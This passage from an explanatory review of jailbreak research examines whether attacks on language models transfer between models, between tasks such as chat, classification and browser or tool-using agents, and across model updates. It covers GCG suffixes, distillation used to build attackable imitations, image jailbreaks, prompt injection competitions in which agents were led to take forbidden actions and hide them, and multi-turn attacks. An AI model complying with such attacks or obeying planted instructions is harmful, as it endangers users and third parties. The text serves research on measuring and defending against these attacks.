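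The researchers then tried to increase transfer by making models more alike. They used distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's responses. The teacher answered only harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests. In one pair, with Gemma 2 as teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, on a measure that rarely exceeded 0.5 for any two models.

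Transfer from student to teacher increased in all three pairs tested, both for ready-made jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes fitted to the student. This is much better evidence than a correlation. It is also worrying in practice, because an attacker could train the student to imitate the teacher without sending the teacher a harmful request.

The distillation result doesn't settle whether similar representations or shared data explain the transfer. Training the student on the teacher's output makes their representations more alike, but it also gives them data in common. Similarity alone also makes the timing hard to explain, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while changes in transfer did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

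If attacks transferred better from model A to model B than from B to A, similarity alone couldn't explain the difference, because similarity is the same in both directions. One model could be easier to attack, or one could produce stronger suffixes. The failures between the two sizes of Llama 2 count less against the theory than they might seem to, because suffixes that barely work on their source model would not be expected to transfer even to a very similar one.

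### A test that would separate them

Zou and colleagues proposed making imitations of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, and checking whether attacks on each imitation work better on its original. A full version needs at least two original models, A and B. The researchers would train two copies of one base model, one on A's responses and the other on B's, then search for attack suffixes on both imitations and try every suffix on both A and B.

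The made-up rates below show what two of the explanations predict.

| Source of the suffixes | Weak target: rate on A | Weak target: rate on B | Resemblance: rate on A | Resemblance: rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of A | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Student of B | 70% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If A is merely weak, suffixes from both students will do well on it. If resemblance matters, each student's suffixes will do best on its own teacher. With r_SA as the rate on teacher A for suffixes from student S, we can measure this by

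$$(r_{AA}-r_{AB})-(r_{BA}-r_{BB})$$

which is 0 in the first case and 80 points in the second. The subtraction removes any general weakness of a teacher. It also removes any advantage that one student's suffixes have on both teachers, at least if these effects simply add up. Each search would need several seeds, since one lucky shared suffix could create the whole pattern.

Either shared data or similar representations could explain a positive result. To distinguish them, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. They could train two students on identical responses from one teacher, but penalise one student for representing text as the teacher does. If transfer falls along with similarity, then similar representations help attacks transfer even when the data is the same. If transfer stays the same, the shared data must aid it in some way other than by making representations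 similar. For a fair comparison, the two students would have to remain equally capable and equally easy to attack directly.

An easier version of this test uses distillation within a model family. In the shared-representation study, distilling Llama 3 8B into the 3B model hardly changed their similarity. If attacks transferred better between such a pair after distillation, that would be evidence against similarity as the main cause of transfer.

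Zou and colleagues' paper includes a partial version of the first experiment. Suffixes fitted to Llama models that had learned from Claude's output had a higher average success rate on commercial models than suffixes from the other sources. But that average covers several targets, so it doesn't show whether the advantage was greatest on Claude, as the shared-data explanation predicts.

### Images that work on one model only

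Vision-language models (VLMs) read images as well as text, so attackers can alter the images too. To make an image jailbreak, an attacker searches for pixel changes that make the model comply with harmful requests in the accompanying text. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other models, and so do some text suffixes, so one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer too.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open vision-language models. Every image worked across many requests on the model it was made for, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or image encoder (the part that processes images). An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, and took about as many steps to make as an image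 for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group.

The pictures worked on other models only when those models were nearly identical to the ones they were made for. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the responses were, so these figures are scores, not success rates. One picture produced a score of about 87.5% on the model it was made for. On three versions with the same starting weights and some extra training data, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. On the same model trained with three passes through its data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. For some target models, a picture fitted to eight closely related models produced almost the maximum score.

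Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give a search too much freedom. A 20-token suffix has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible values. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, each with 256 levels, has

$$256^{512\times512\times3}\approx10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

There are so many possible images that a search can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or even of eight. The researchers tried hard to find image attacks that transfer to other models and mostly failed, but they don't claim that such attacks are impossible.

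### Why text and images might differ

A partly overlapping team offered another explanation a year later. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation of that input. They begin with a network that computes

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

where φ(x) is the internal representation of input x, and w is a list of weights that turns it into an output. A second network can use a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and rotate its weights to compensate. The two networks then give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally.

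Adding a change δ directly to the representation is different. It alters the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). In two dimensions, let w and δ both be (1, 0). The first output changes by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 1), and the second output doesn't change at all. For a random rotation in H dimensions, and the attack that works best on the first network, the average size of the second effect relative to the first is about

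$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

which is 1.2% when H is 4,096. Half the time, it would also push in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture, although formally an input, acts like a change to the representation. In the VLMs they studied, a projector converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and each VLM learns its own conversion. When they skipped the projector and optimised its output directly, the attacks did transfer. That supports their account, but an outsider can send a hosted model only a picture, not projector output.

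They also fitted GCG suffixes to pairs of VLMs and tested them on 14 others without any image. Some suffixes reached a 100% success rate on a new model, but a single suffix's rate could range from 0% to 100% across targets. Changing the text rather than the representation clearly makes transfer possible, but not dependable. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target used the same underlying language model.

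Another experiment tested attacks on language models that optimise the numbers representing a prompt's tokens, without requiring them to match real tokens. These attacks rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in their last stage of fine-tuning. One measure of similarity was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

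The result fits the shared-representation explanation but is ambiguous in the same way as distillation, because these versions also shared almost all their training data. A second similarity measure separated the groups less well. It was above 0.99 for related versions but reached 0.99 for some independent pairs, so a high value doesn't guarantee transfer. The conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, treats the alignment of internal representations as the deciding factor in transfer.

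Other researchers are still looking for images that transfer, including in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026). *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 36 to 57% on Google's Gemini using image changes made on open models, compared with 1 to 5% for a plain attack. Text can transfer by itself, so researchers need to keep the accompanying text the same and change only the picture before crediting such a gain to the image.

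## Whether an attack works on other tasks

The suffixes and images in those transfer tests were all meant to get a model to answer a harmful request. Language models also sort reviews, solve maths problems and operate software, and an attack that gets past refusals in a chat may not work on these tasks.

One reason is that success means something different for each task. Suppose our bakery gives its model several jobs. In the customer chat, an attack succeeds if the model reveals the secret ingredient. When the model sorts customer reviews, an attack succeeds if a few added words make it file a positive review as a complaint. When it manages the bakery's email, it must find the recipe and send it to the right address for the attack to succeed. When it works out the flour order, the attack succeeds if the total is wrong.

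The attacker's access changes too. A customer in the chat writes the whole message, reads the answer and can try again, while someone who hides an instruction in a supplier's web page controls only part of what the model reads and may never see the result. The input and output formats also differ, so a suffix that makes a model open its reply by agreeing may not help if the reply has to be a correctly formatted command to another program. A success rate measured on chat refusals is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack works on another task, which has to be tested directly.

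### Early attacks on text classifiers

Researchers looked for universal attacks on language software before chat models existed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, short strings of words that cause the same error on any input. Their search used gradients to choose which words to swap, as GCG later did.

Adding a three-word trigger to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. Triggers found by similar searches made question-answering models give an answer the researchers had chosen, and made GPT-2, an early text generator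 from OpenAI, write racist text.

The method worked on all these tasks, but each task needed its own search. Wallace and colleagues tested whether triggers transferred to other models, not to other tasks. Their explanation for the inference triggers suggests that many wouldn't transfer to other tasks. Several of these triggers were negative words such as "nobody", which are associated with contradiction in the training data. A model can learn this association instead of comparing the two sentences. Because the association is specific to one dataset, there is no obvious reason why a word that exploits it would mislead a model doing a different task.

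*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the search using code based on the original release, and reports triggers and accuracy similar to those of 2019. The results for natural language inference do look similar. Accuracy fell from 91% to 0.1% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. On contradictions it fell by only 13 to 20 points, compared with 8 to 19 in the original study.

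The sentiment results are less alike. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Reviews | 2019: no trigger | 2019: trigger | 2026: no trigger | 2026: trigger | 2026: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 86.2% | 29.1% | 91.0% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Negative | 86.6% | 23.6% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 20.3% |

The new triggers look much stronger, but they consist of words that express sentiment, which Wallace and colleagues had banned. A positive review that now opens with three insults is no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that labels it negative may not be wrong. Arockiaraj and colleagues also measured accuracy on the development set, which the 2019 study had used for its search, rather than on separate test data.

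The last column comes from a simpler attack that sampled words at random and kept the most effective. On positive reviews, it did nearly as well as the gradient search. The printed accuracies are consistent with a set of 444 reviews, so the two attacks differ by only 12 reviews. The re-run reproduces the inference result, but its sentiment figures are for an easier attack.

### When the input has to keep its meaning

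The same problem affected attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The new answer is an error only if the text still means what it did before. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, had preserved the meaning. Their average agreement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

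The team then tightened TextFooler's limits on how far a new word or sentence could differ in meaning from the old one, until the average rating was about 4. They also added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limits on meaning caused nearly all the fall. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than 2 points, while removing the limit on individual words raised it to 53–87%.

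Holding the rules constant also changed which attack looked better. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's original rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of 1,000 reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the strict rules the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. GeneticAttack needed over 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler may still have been more practical.

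*Elephant in the Room* (2020) came to a similar conclusion about a range of attacks. Most of them fooled the classifiers, but the altered text was often unnatural and didn't properly keep its original label.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent condition is the one in *JailMeter*, that the response has to answer the original request.

### From chat to tools

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested in *AgentHarm* whether a chat jailbreak also works on agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or an email account. They wrote 110 harmful tasks and expanded them to 440 by leaving out details or adding hints. Each task needs two to eight different tools, all harmless imitations.

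The jailbreak was a fixed template from earlier work on chat models. The researchers changed it slightly, for example to mention tool calls, and tuned it mainly on one task. They measured success with a harm score, the average share of a task's checks that the agent passed, such as whether it sent a message to the right address. Like an average StrongREJECT score, the harm score is not an attack success rate.

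| Model | Harm score, direct request | Harm score, template | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

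The template worked very well on the new task for the first three models and not at all for the last two. Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 80.5% with the template and a slightly higher one without it, which shows why a direct request is a necessary baseline.

When the template worked, the agents remained competent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the template on tasks it didn't refuse, almost the same as its 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. By contrast, many of the chat attacks that Souly and colleagues tested for StrongREJECT made answers worse. The agent result comes from only one template, however.

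To compare agents with chat directly, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some tasks so that a model could answer them in a single reply without tools. The table shows how often each model refused when the researchers used the template.

| Model | Refusals as an agent | Refusals in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.2% | 100% |
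| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.9% | 72.7% |

The template, originally a chat jailbreak, worked better on agents for three of the four models, perhaps partly because the researchers had adapted it to tool use. The paper describes refusals as systematically higher in chat, but Haiku's refusal rate was 18 points lower there. The paper says the comparison covers 76 tasks, but the printed percentages fit 44. With 44 tasks, the margins of error for these differences are between about 14 and 19 points, so all four differences are probably real.

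### Chat suffixes on browser agents

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks in two forms, one for a chatbot and one for an agent that controls a web browser. For example, a user asks the chatbot for a fraudulent email, while the agent has to write it in a webmail page. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests and attempted 74% of the browser tasks.

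They then applied attacks to the browser tasks that each agent had refused. These included rewriting the requests by hand and adding a single GCG suffix, which had been fitted earlier to smaller chat models and was used unchanged on every task. The published rates include tasks that the agent had already attempted when asked directly, which makes the suffix look stronger than it was. For example, GPT-4o's rate with the suffix is 89%, but it had attempted 74 of those 89 tasks without an attack. Subtracting the direct successes gives the results below.

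| Model behind the agent | Attempted when asked directly | GCG suffix on the rest | Human rewriting on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 of 100 | 15 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 18 of 33 | 32 of 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 8 of 78 | 48 of 78 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 7 of 87 | 50 of 87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 3 of 89 | 29 of 89 |

The suffix worked on over half of the remaining tasks for the two GPT-4 models and on about a tenth or less for the other models. Kumar and colleagues don't report a second direct attempt, so some of these successes might have come just from asking again, although running the models at a temperature of 0 should have limited this effect. Human rewriting did far better, but people wrote new text for each task. The result therefore shows that the method carries over to other tasks, but not that text written for one task works on another.

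These rates aren't comparable with the AgentHarm scores. In the browser test, an attack counted as successful if the agent tried to do something harmful, even if the agent failed. AgentHarm gives credit only for the parts of a task that an agent gets right.

What makes agents more compliant is still unclear. Kumar and colleagues gave the chat models tools, or put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request. Neither change alone raised compliance much, except the long page for Gemini. Chiang (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, points to a combination of features in web agents, which put the user's goal in the system prompt, act in several steps and keep a running record of what they have seen and done. Chiang also warns that tests on mock-up websites may mislead, and Kumar and colleagues used mock-ups for 77 of their 100 tasks.

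Coding agents show a similar gap. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites work by Saha and colleagues in which putting a model inside a coding agent raised the jailbreak success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average.

### Competitions on agents and prompt injection

Two public competitions provide far more attacks than any laboratory study. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their rules, either by writing to them directly or by planting instructions in material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition, which was limited to planted instructions and covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer.

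| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last row, calculated from the totals, can't show whether agents improved between the two events, because the models, scenarios, participants and definition of success all changed. In the second competition, an attack had to cause a harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. A similar success rate under this stricter rule could even mean that the attacks worked better.

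The first competition's headline success rate is 12.7%, almost four times the figure in the table, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8% for planted instructions and 4.2% for direct messages. Participants chose which scenarios to attack by each route, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a low success rate in direct chat is poor evidence of safety against prompt injection.

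All 22 models in the first competition failed at least once in every scenario. Each model faced a very large number of attempts and one successful attack was enough to count (a best-of-K result), so this doesn't mean that any one attack worked everywhere. To find attacks that carried over, the organisers turned each successful single-message attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then linked attacks that were nearly identical but had different goals, so each cluster amounted to a shared template.

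One template, with a slot for the harmful request, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%, and Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. This is strong evidence that some attacks generalise across different tasks. But the organisers picked this template as an example of an unusually general attack, and most successful attacks were specific to one scenario and one model.

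In the second competition, some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A strategy is looser than a template, since two attacks can share an idea but few words. The organisers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They seem to have chosen these attacks because they didn't transfer, so the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks fail to transfer.

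### Conversations and single messages

Some jailbreaks spread a request over several messages, each of which may look harmless. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024) found that people using such conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that had kept automated single-message attacks below 10%. This made a strong case for multi-turn jailbreaks, but the comparison also replaced automated attackers with people.

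*M2S* (2025) partly separates the effect of what people wrote from the effect of spreading it over several turns. It rewrote successful human conversations as single prompts, which succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. For those attacks, the wording seems to have mattered more than the use of several turns.

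Conversations also give an attacker more chances, because a program that can send ten messages, go back after a refusal and start again gets many responses from the target. A conversation with ten responses therefore shows that the conversation itself helps only if it succeeds more often than a set of ten single-message attempts.

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) compared automated conversations with repeated single-message attacks on StrongREJECT requests, using versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Once it accounted for what an attacker learns from refusals, the two methods did about equally well. Much of the apparent advantage of conversations could therefore come from the number of attempts.

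*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that budgets and judges also distort comparisons between conversational attacks. The researchers re-ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first giving each attack its original settings and judge, with up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges without restarts, and finally required three judges to agree on each success. The table shows the results on GPT-5.

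| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten exchanges, original judge | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second because its score fell less than the others did. Foot-In-The-Door hardly needed its larger budget, but fewer than half of its successes convinced all three judges. The final column may be too low for every attack, since a single mistaken judge can reject a real success. The 7-point gap between X-Teaming and Crescendo is also within the margin for two independent runs.

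Another experiment compared two ways to vary an attack. X-Teaming plans a different strategy for each conversation, while Crescendo follows one fixed strategy. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly at a high temperature, with X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and starting again. After enough runs, it did about as well as X-Teaming's planned strategies. Repetition again accounted for much of the success that seemed to come from a more elaborate method, although this study didn't include repeated single-message attacks.

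### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

On reasoning tasks, an attacker may want a wrong answer instead of a forbidden one. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) added short, irrelevant sentences to maths problems, such as a remark about how much cats sleep. The researchers found these sentences by attacking DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, then tried them on DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering. They report that the sentences raised the chance of a wrong answer by more than 300%, and the remark about cats alone more than doubled it.

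These triggers avoid the fault that Morris and colleagues found in synonym attacks, because adding a fact about cats doesn't change the solution to an equation. But a relative increase can make a small effect look large. A 300% rise could take the error rate from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, and only the second would make a model useless for maths.

Models sometimes get ordinary problems wrong, so a replication would have to allow as many attempts at the unmodified problem as at the attacked version. It should also test ordinary sentences of the same length, to show whether the chosen sentences have any effect that other distractions don't.

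None of these experiments tested whether a trigger that causes wrong answers also gets past refusals, or whether a jailbreak suffix works on maths problems or film reviews. AgentHarm allowed only one message from the user, so it can't show whether attacks that take several messages carry over to its tasks. A direct test would give one model the same fixed strings across several tasks and compare their effects with those of neutral strings of equal length. It would have to report each task separately, since an average of wrong labels, wrong sums and harmful actions would have no clear meaning.

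## Whether old attacks still work on newer models

Models change, and a jailbreak that works one year may fail the next. Anyone with a copy of Llama 2's weights can still test the model that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023. But a second team using a commercial service often can't access the original model, so if an old attack fails, there are several possible explanations.

### Why a replay on a commercial service can fail

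A company may have put a different model behind the same name since an attack was tested. JailbreakBench's GPT-3.5 target, for example, was version 1106. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lets customers choose automatic updates, and its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* lists 1106 among the versions those updates would replace with 0125.

The company may instead have added a filter, a separate program that checks prompts before they reach the model or responses before they reach the user. Our bakery could block every message that mentions the secret ingredient without changing its model.

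Later versions of a model may also have been trained on the published prompts. Chao and colleagues said they released the JailbreakBench prompts partly because they hoped developers would train models on them.

Finally, the developer may have retired the model that was originally attacked. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 model targeted in JailbreakBench. Make, a service for automating office tasks, said in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that existing workflows would switch to GPT-4.1 but might still display the old name. A researcher who replayed the JailbreakBench prompts through such a workflow could mistake a GPT-4.1 result for a GPT-4 one.

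OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, although some customers may be able to arrange longer access. Many of the matched-settings tests in Jailbreak Foundry used GPT-4o. The unexplained 16-point gap for ISA was on GPT-4.1, so most outsiders have only weeks left to investigate it.

Each explanation should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
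|---|---|
| Different model | Answers to harmless prompts have changed too |
| New filter | Harmless answers are the same, but attacks get an error or a stock message |
| Training on published prompts | Published prompts fail more often than unpublished ones from the same search |
| Retirement | The service rejects the model's name or reports a different one |

For these checks, the original team has to record the model's answers to a set of harmless prompts, ideally at a temperature of 0, and keep some of its successful attack prompts unpublished. Suppose it finds 80 working prompts and publishes a random 40. A year later, 10% of the published prompts and 70% of the unpublished ones still work. The success rate has fallen by 90 percentage points for the published prompts and 30 for the unpublished ones, so publication probably accounts for about 60 of the 90 points.

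Evidence for different explanations of why an old attack fails can overlap. Training a model on published attacks may also change its harmless answers, and a company can retrain a model and add a filter in the same week. Even an unpublished prompt is not completely secret, because the company received it during the first test.

### The fall after JailbreakBench's release

In Chao and colleagues' first test, GCG suffixes found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of requests to GPT-4. In their second test, dated 5 June 2024, after they had released their prompts, the success rate on GPT-3.5 had fallen to about 5%, with no similar fall on GPT-4.

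A drop from 47% to 5% on 100 requests has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance can't explain it. Ordinary differences in hosting are also too small to explain it. When Chao and colleagues ran open models through a hosting company instead of on their own machines, success rates changed by at most 1 to 3 points.

Their suspicion that safety patches caused the fall is plausible, since they had shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publishing them. But OpenAI could have caused it without using those prompts, because a filter can reject any improbable text, including GCG's suffixes. When Chao and colleagues put such a filter in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 80% to 3%, while the rate for PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, stayed at 69%.

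Unlike a list of known strings, a filter of this kind would stop new GCG suffixes as well as the published ones. Chao and colleagues don't report a new search on the changed service, so we can't tell from their result which kind of patch OpenAI made, if any.

They give a similar explanation for why a hand-written template worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but none to either GPT model. They think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular. However, the template also failed on every request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta controls. Meta may have trained against the same template, or general refusal training may have been enough to block it on all three models.

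### Eleven attacks on twelve models

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues, who developed JailMeter, published a broader comparison. They sent the 660 inputs from their test of judges (11 attacks on 60 requests) to four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest within a model family. The researchers take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

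Huang and colleagues mostly reused the same inputs across models. They made these inputs once, using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o mini wherever an attack needed a model. A PAIR prompt fitted to one model's responses, for example, may fail on another model even if that model is no safer. The decline is therefore good evidence that old inputs work less well on newer models, but weaker evidence that the attack methods do.

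Small models sometimes had lower success rates than large ones because they couldn't follow complicated attacks. If an attack hides a request in a program, the model has to work out what the program asks before it can give a harmful answer. We can separate the two steps:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{understands})$$

Suppose a small model understands 40% of the attacks and complies with 80% of those, so 32% of the attacks succeed. A large model understands 95% and complies with 40% of those, so 38% succeed. The small model looks safer, although it is twice as likely to comply with an attack it understands.

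Researchers can test whether a model is able to handle a disguised request by putting a harmless question in the same disguise and checking whether the model answers it correctly, much as Souly and colleagues did with general knowledge questions. Without this check, a developer could mistake a lack of ability for safety and find that the next, more capable version is easier to attack.

Some attacks also did much worse than in their original papers because the judge rejects an answer if the attack has changed the meaning of the request. This reason is unrelated to the age of the models.

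The judge here was a smaller, cheaper version of JailMeter. It agreed with 95% of the human labels, but it was checked only on responses from GPT-4o mini, so its accuracy on the other 11 models is uncertain. With 60 requests, a success rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 13 points. The broad trend is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

### Old jailbreaks that still work

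DeepSeek's models show that a company can release a new model without fixing a known weakness. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). More than a year later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research nonprofit FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly.

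They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers still had substance.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests, but two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time, which implies that there were more than 200. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A single jailbreak can't show how often old ones still work, but it does show that an attack can keep working after a public warning and the release of a new model.

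Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter. The model's published weights therefore don't explain the result, even though DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Four other published attacks hardly worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested them as baselines for a new attack. Two of the four were PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, a 2024 method that puts many example exchanges before the request. The table gives their success rates on 80 HarmBench requests.

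| Target model | PAIR | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9% | 0% |

Judged by these attacks alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have seemed the safest of the five models. The other two baselines did no better against it, with success rates of 0% and 1%. FAR.AI tested the model in May, while He and Li cite a release from August, so the two teams may have tested different versions under the same name. He and Li didn't test the social media jailbreak, so their results can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed it by then.

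PAIR did worse on all four newer models than on GPT-4o, but many-shot jailbreaking did better on two of them. The 0% success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o is unlikely to mean that the model couldn't follow such a long prompt, because the attack succeeded 44% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The table shows that a newer model can be more vulnerable to an old attack than an older model is, but it doesn't show how one company's models have changed, because these models come from four companies.

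### GPT-5.6 Sol and blocked inputs

He and Li's own attack had success rates of 72% to 86%, as scored by GPT-4, on 50 AdvBench requests to the three newer commercial models in the table. After telling the companies about the attack, they tested it again on a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did much worse, and the four older attacks all had a 0% success rate on the AdvBench requests. OpenAI's service blocked some inputs before they reached the model.

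The zeros for the older attacks don't establish a decline, because all four had already scored 0% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the same requests and a GPT-4 judge. The choice of requests mattered, since PAIR scored 30% on HarmBench. In their main tests, He and Li also limited PAIR to at most 15 prompts per request, compared with 90 in JailbreakBench, although they report a similar pattern on some models with the higher limit.

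The fall for their own attack is more informative, but it has two plausible causes. OpenAI may have used the disclosure to defend against this specific attack, or GPT-5.6 Sol may resist such attacks in general. The new test came after the disclosure, so the timing fits either explanation.

The blocked inputs complicate the results further. For an ordinary user of the service, a block is a failed attack, whatever the model would have done. For a researcher studying the model itself, it is a missing result. Let n be the number of requests, s the number of successes and b the number of requests that a filter blocked. With one input per request, the success rate against the service is

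$$\frac{s}{n}$$

while the rate against the model without its filter could be anywhere between

$$\frac{s}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+b}{n}$$

Suppose a team sends 50 requests to a service. The filter blocks 20 and the model answers six of the other 30. The service answered 12% of the requests, but the model alone could have answered anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how it would have handled the blocked ones. Dropping the blocked requests gives six out of 30, or 20%, but this is right only if the blocked requests were typical, and a filter is more likely to block the most obviously harmful ones.

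Software can make this choice without anyone noticing. Jailbreak Foundry, for example, leaves out failed calls, so it would also leave out any blocked input that looked like a failed call. A judge that searches for refusal phrases could even count an empty reply as a successful attack. A paper should therefore give separate counts for blocked inputs, refusals and harmful answers.

A test of old attacks on a newer model should also include harmless requests, because a service that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%. Part of Llama 2's resistance to jailbreaks may come from refusing requests on these topics even when they are harmless.

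### Broader robustness or known inputs

When an old attack stops working, the model may have become harder to attack in general, or the service may only recognise the published inputs. The most useful test is to replay the old inputs and run a fresh search for new ones on the same new model, using the same requests and judge for both. If both fail, the model has probably become more robust, at least to that method. If the replay fails but the new search succeeds, the weakness is still there.

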